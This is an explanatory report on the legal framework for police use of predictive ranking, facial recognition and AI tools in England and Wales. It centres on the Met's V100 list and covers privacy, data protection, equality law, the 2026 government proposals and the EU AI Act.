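No single law governs how police in England and Wales use prediction, video search or AI assistants, and Parliament has not banned predictive policing. Chief constables rely on general police powers, and privacy, data protection and equality law limit what they can do. These laws give a man on a ranked list several rights, but he can rarely use them because the police do not tell him he is on the list. In November 2026 the government promised a new legal framework and a watchdog, mainly for facial recognition.

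### The law for a man on a ranked list

Suppose two women in London separately report the same man for rape within a year. He denies it and the police have not charged him, but the two reports put him on the Met's V100 list. Officers can then compare his photograph with images from other investigations, check where his car has been and look for other offences to arrest him for. No Act of Parliament mentions such a list, so the Met has to justify it under general laws.

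#### Police powers

Under judge-made common law, the police have a duty to prevent and detect crime. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that this allows them to collect and store information about people. The case concerned John Catt, an elderly peaceful protester whose attendance at demonstrations police had recorded in a database on "domestic extremism". The Met therefore needed no new legislation to start the V100.

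More intrusive steps need a specific legal power. To arrest the man, an officer must reasonably suspect him of a particular offence and have a good reason for making the arrest. Either rape report might justify an arrest, but his place in the ranking would not strengthen the grounds for one. Covert surveillance needs authorisation under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000.

#### Privacy

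Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life. Police can interfere with it only if they have a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime, and if the interference is necessary and proportionate. In its data protection assessment, the Metropolitan Police accepts that the V100 interferes with this right. It justifies the interference with four questions that the Supreme Court set out in a 2013 case about an Iranian bank, Bank Mellat:

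- Is the aim important enough to limit a right?
- Is the measure rationally connected to the aim?
- Would something less intrusive work?
- Do the benefits outweigh the effect on people's rights?

The Met has good answers to the first two questions, since it wants to prevent rape and murder by arresting dangerous men sooner. On the third, it concedes that ranking more than 35,000 people could count as intrusive, but says that less intrusive ways of setting priorities have proved "far less accurate and effective". It cites low conviction rates and reluctant witnesses as support, but does not compare the methods' results.

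Its answer to the fourth question is that the programme is limited to the most serious allegations against a small number of people. That is true of the investigations, but the ranking covers every eligible suspect, and the Met stores the full list each month, including men with very low scores. The Met has to score them all to find the top 100, but that does not explain why it needs to keep the other names.

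In the Catt case in 2019, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the police had breached a peaceful protester's privacy by keeping records on him without enough need or adequate safeguards. A man whom two women have accused of rape has a much weaker complaint than Catt, and a weaker one than a man near the bottom of the ranking whom the police have no plans to target.

#### Data protection

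Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 covers personal data that police use for law enforcement. The data must be accurate, relevant and not excessive, and police may keep it no longer than necessary. As far as possible, police must distinguish facts from opinions, and suspects from convicted offenders, victims and witnesses. The Information Commissioner found that police had mixed possible victims with suspects in the Gangs Matrix, among other failings.

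In its assessment, the Met blurs one of these distinctions. It says the list will contain male suspects who "have committed serious violent & sex crimes", but acknowledges elsewhere that a suspect may not be guilty. An officer who read only the first description could easily treat the man in the example as a convicted rapist.

How long the police keep his data depends on where the data go. The Met deletes the comparison of his car's movements with unsolved offences after 12 months. Europol deletes his name if it finds no match, but otherwise keeps it for another three years. The Met permanently keeps an audit record of everyone it has assigned for investigation. An auditor may need to know how many of these men the police later cleared, but probably doesn't need their names.

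Some of the exemptions that the Met cites for withholding information come from the general data protection rules, which do not govern police work under Part 3. Under Part 3, police can refuse a person's request for their data only to the extent, and for as long as, the refusal is necessary and proportionate, for example to protect an investigation. A blanket policy of secrecy is therefore hard to defend once a case has closed, even if the Met could justify refusing the same request earlier.

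#### Automated decisions

Until recently, police could not make a significant decision about someone by automated means alone unless the law required or authorised it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed this rule. Police can now make most such decisions automatically if they tell the person affected, let that person respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, remain more tightly restricted. Police can withhold these safeguards to protect an investigation, provided a human promptly reconsiders the decision.

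These rules apply only to decisions that have a significant adverse effect and are made without "meaningful human involvement". The V100 probably falls outside them because, although software calculates the score, police staff check the names and decide what to do. The man could argue that the score in effect determines what happens to him, because nobody would have considered him without it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument about credit scores that lenders relied on heavily, but British courts do not have to follow that ruling.

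His argument would be stronger if officers approved every name after looking at it for a few seconds. The Met could show that this isn't happening by publishing how many of the top 100 names officers remove each month, and why.

The 2025 Act also weakened a safeguard for people in his position. Police must still log who looked up or disclosed personal data in their automated systems, but they no longer have to log the reason. If an officer looked him up out of curiosity, no one could tell from the log alone.

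### Bridges and the equality duty

The public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The duty concerns how a body makes a decision, so a police force can meet it and still adopt a tool that affects one ethnic group more than others, as long as it has properly considered that effect.

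The Court of Appeal explained what this means for police technology in August 2020. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, had challenged South Wales Police with Liberty's support, after the force used live facial recognition cameras at a shopping street and a protest where he was present. The court ruled for him on three points:

- The force's policies gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, so the interference with privacy had no adequate legal basis.
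- Its data protection impact assessment was defective because it wrongly assumed that the cameras did not infringe Article 8.
- It had breached the equality duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

The judges faulted the force for failing to check whether the software was biased, though they did not find that it was. The supplier had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the court held that this did not excuse the force from its own duty. The court also held that having an officer look at each match before acting was not enough. A force that buys video search software should therefore check, before using it, whether it misses or confuses people from some ethnic groups more often than others.

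The V100 would do better than the South Wales cameras on the first point, because fixed, published criteria determine who can be ranked. It also has no secret training data. Any bias would come from the crime reports or from the index's values for different offences, and the Met can examine both.

The equality duty is a greater risk for the Met. The duty applies before a decision as well as afterwards, but the Met's published equality assessment dates from October 2024, 16 months after the programme began. An earlier version may exist. The Met has considered the ethnic disparity in writing, which a court might accept as due regard. But it has not published the comparison with convictions that it promised, and *Bridges* suggests that a force can't just assume its tool is fair.

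The duty does not entitle the man to any particular result. To seek one, he would need to claim indirect discrimination, which occurs when a rule puts one group at a disadvantage and the body using it cannot show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A Black man could argue that Black men are over-represented on the list. The Met would reply that it is protecting women from serious violence, and would probably have a good defence if it could show that the ranking was equally reliable for each ethnic group.

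### What he could find out and challenge

The Act requires police to publish general information about how they use data, but it does not normally require them to write to every suspect. The Metropolitan Police argues that its "extensive consultation with the public" has made people aware that it may target men suspected of several offences against women. That may be true of Londoners who follow policing, but the consultation does not tell a targeted man that he is a target. He would probably have to guess, perhaps after officers had stopped him several times.

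| Route | What it could achieve | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the Met for his data | A copy of his record, or a correction | The Met can refuse in order to protect an investigation |
| Complaint to the Information Commissioner | A check on whether the refusal was lawful | The Commissioner would not reveal what the Met had lawfully withheld |
| Judicial review | A ruling that the list, or his place on it, is unlawful | He must usually apply within three months |
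| Discrimination claim | Compensation | He needs evidence about how the list affects different groups, normally within six months |
| Criminal trial | Disclosure of material that helps his defence | Only available if the police charge him |

Even a successful request might not help much. If a woman falsely accused him of rape, the police can still accurately record that she accused him, so he may have no right to have that record removed. He could ask the police to add that he disputes the accusation. His right to a correction is more useful if the Met has confused him with someone else, counted one report twice or failed to record an acquittal.

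Campaign groups can bring some of these challenges without waiting for a man to learn that he is listed, as Liberty did when it took the Gangs Matrix to court. They can argue that the whole system is unlawful, but they are less able to discover that one person's record is wrong.

### The new legal framework

The existing law is hard to follow even for a technology that police use openly. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) gives the example of someone in Croydon who wants to understand the legal basis for live facial recognition on their high street. They would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document, and the local force's policy, legal documents and impact assessments.

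The consultation opened on 4 December 2025 and asked about three groups of technology. Biometric tools match physical features such as faces. "Inferential" tools analyse people's movements to judge their emotions or actions, for example by alerting police when someone paces repeatedly at a known suicide spot. Object recognition finds belongings such as bags, clothes and vehicles. In the consultation's example, it searches hundreds of hours of CCTV for a man wearing a particular jacket, which is what AI video search does.

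Prediction based on crime records does not fit any of these groups. The V100 involves inferences about men, but these come from reports rather than from how the men move. The Home Office also excluded covert uses, which other legislation covers.

JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, proposed broader rules covering any law enforcement tool that identifies, monitors or profiles people, or infers information about them, whatever technology it uses. That would include the V100. Privacy International wanted the law to prohibit inferential tools, among other uses. In its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), the ICO supported responsible police use of biometrics and greater legal clarity, but insisted that data protection law remain central.

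#### The government's response

The Home Office had promised to respond within 12 weeks of the consultation closing on 12 February 2026, but it took almost 38. It received 1,261 completed online submissions and 588 separate emails, which it did not treat as representative of public opinion, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

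The government promised a law covering "biometrics, facial recognition, and similar technologies" for police and other public bodies in its response, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). A single new oversight body will take over and expand the work of existing ones. In extreme cases, it will be able to seek a court injunction to stop a force using a technology, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Ministers will also write a statutory code of practice in consultation with the new body.

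| Tool | In the consultation's three groups? | Position after the response |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition | Yes | Covered |
| Video search by clothing or vehicle | Yes | Unclear until the government publishes the bill |
| V100 and crime maps | No | Apparently not covered |

The announcement also says that "any technologies used by law enforcement" must undergo rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender or race. Taken literally, this would cover the V100, crime maps and assistants such as CoPA. But the announcement is about facial recognition, so the requirement may apply only to the technologies in the new framework. If ministers mean it literally, they will need to put it in the bill.

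In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the proposals, including the plan to let Parliament add other technologies later. He wanted to know how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, who would judge whether each technology was acceptable, and whether the new body would have enough money. On 17 November he was still waiting for the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the framework. Until Parliament passes the bill, existing law continues to apply.

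### National guidance and the public register

The police chiefs' council has published guidance on AI through the College of Policing, including shared principles it adopted in 2023. The College also issues professional guidance on data-driven technologies. Forces should take this guidance into account, but a chief constable can depart from it for a good reason.

The government's factsheet, *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)*, says that forces should make a "robust assessment of algorithms before use", but no national rule requires them to send a tool to PoliceAI for testing or wait for the results. A force that skips PoliceAI's laboratory could still breach the equality duty if it has not checked for bias in some other way. It must also assess the privacy risks before any high-risk use of personal data. The law therefore requires forces to examine many tools, but it lets each force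 decide how and sets no common standard for a tool to pass.

The Home Office wants PoliceAI both to help forces adopt AI "rapidly but responsibly" and to test the products. Its director answers to the College's chief executive and board, and the Home Office sets its annual objectives. Combining the two roles is useful because people who help forces install a tool will learn where it fails, but a centre that depends on successful adoption also has a reason to be lenient. *Policing White Paper* (2026), by the charity JUSTICE, welcomes the centre but argues that it must be independent and that the public should see evaluations and impact assessments as well as a list of tools.

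#### The register

PoliceAI is developing the public register with CENTRIC, a research centre at Sheffield Hallam University. The UK Government promised a first version by autumn 2026 when it launched PoliceAI in June. It is unclear whether that version has appeared. For each AI tool in use, the register should explain what the tool does, why the force uses it, what the risks are and how the force reduces them.

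The government "expects" every chief constable to complete the register and says it will act if they do not, but does not say how. It also expects entries to follow the exemptions in freedom of information law. Statewatch's *England and Wales growing gap between power and regulation of police AI* concluded that the register would be neither comprehensive nor compulsory, since forces could leave out information to protect investigations, commercial interests or national security. The government's promise to act makes that conclusion a little too pessimistic, but a legal duty would be much easier to enforce. Mandatory transparency was also one of 26 recommendations in a 2026 report by university researchers, as described by Police Professional.

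A more basic problem is that a register limited to AI could list a tool that transcribes meetings but omit the V100, the monthly ranking of London's most dangerous men. The government defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or other outputs. The V100 uses no AI, and a map that counts last year's knife crimes would probably also fall outside the definition. Listing any software that ranks people or places for police attention would solve this problem.

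### Attempts to restrict prediction in Parliament

In June 2025 Siân Berry, a Green MP, proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would have banned predictive policing, but MPs did not adopt it. The ban would have gone well beyond the later facial recognition proposals, because it would have covered tools that use only police records.

The House of Lords discussed police use of AI at committee stage on 22 January 2026, three days after reports of Marsh's V1000 plan. Lord Katz promised to send peers examples of how the police were using it. In his letter of 4 February, he described transcription, redaction, crime classification and the management of digital evidence. He did not mention prediction, the V1000 or the dozens of forces that, by Amnesty's count, had used predictive tools.

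The letter drew on the white paper, which also barely mentions prediction, so the omission may not have been deliberate. Still, the letter presented police AI to peers mostly as a tool for office work, and no ban followed.

### Would the EU's ban cover the V100?

Since February 2025, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act has banned AI systems that assess or predict the risk of someone committing a crime based solely on profiling them or on their personality traits. Profiling means using automated processing to evaluate things about a person, such as their behaviour or movements. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts. The Act does not apply to police in England and Wales, but it is a useful test for predictive systems there.

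The V100 would probably pass it for two separate reasons. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules people have written, and the V100's software just adds up values from a fixed table. The ranking also uses reports of specific offences, so it would not put a man on the list because of his age, address or friends.

The second reason is debatable. It is a verifiable fact that two women reported the man, but not that he raped them. If an allegation counts as an objective fact, the ban protects very few people the police already suspect. If only proven offences count, police could not use AI to connect several credible reports against a man who had frightened his victims into silence. The Act's preamble refers to "reasonable suspicion", which favours the first reading because police can have reasonable suspicion without a conviction.

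| Tool | Is it an AI system? | Likely result under the EU Act |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | Probably not | Allowed |
| V1000 with a trained model | Yes | Probably allowed as "high-risk" if it ranked men on specific reports |
| West Midlands "most serious violence" model | Yes | Probably banned for people whom no facts linked to a crime |
| Crime map | Depends on the method | Outside the ban, because it does not assess individuals |

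High-risk systems must meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, although these start later than the ban. A V1000 built with AI would therefore face stricter rules than the V100, even if both produced the same names. This is partly justified, because an outsider can check a sum more easily than a trained model. But the consequences for a man on the list are the same either way, and British rules could avoid this difference by covering the ranking itself, as JUSTICE's proposal would.

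### A ban, binding rules or local discretion

Supporters of a ban argue that the state should not treat people as criminals for what they might do. This argument is most persuasive for tools like the West Midlands model, which could score someone partly on contacts or on having been a victim. It is less persuasive for the man in the example. If a ban covered the V100, the police would still have to investigate both rape reports, but they would lose a way of noticing that both concerned the same man.

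Liberty wants binding rules and an independent regulator. Two of its demands could help the man, because police would have to tell anyone affected by an AI-assisted decision and give them enough information to challenge it. Telling a violent person immediately could prompt them to intimidate their victims. Parliament could instead require police to tell people once the risk had passed, and let an independent reviewer inspect the list in the meantime. The rules would help the man only if they also covered rankings that use no AI.

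The current system lets chief constables decide whether to use a tool. The argument for this is that they answer for public safety in their area and can weigh a tool's cost, accuracy and public acceptance there. A national rule could also delay a tool that would have protected someone. But leaving the decision to chief constables makes the safeguards depend heavily on each force checking its own work. For example, the Met wrote the V100's risk assessment and rated the risks, and it decides whether to publish its test results.

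Elected police and crime commissioners are supposed to hold chief constables to account, but the government plans to abolish them. JUSTICE is concerned that local authorities will take over police scrutiny without extra money. Local oversight can be effective. The mayor's office, which has this role in London, blocked the Met's larger Palantir contract. But it could do so because the Met needed approval for the purchase, and a force that builds its own ranking may have no purchase to submit.

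On 25 November 2026, Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology, including how forces use AI and what governance would keep that use proportionate. The committee invites written evidence until 3 February 2027 (Home Affairs Committee, *New inquiry*, 2026).
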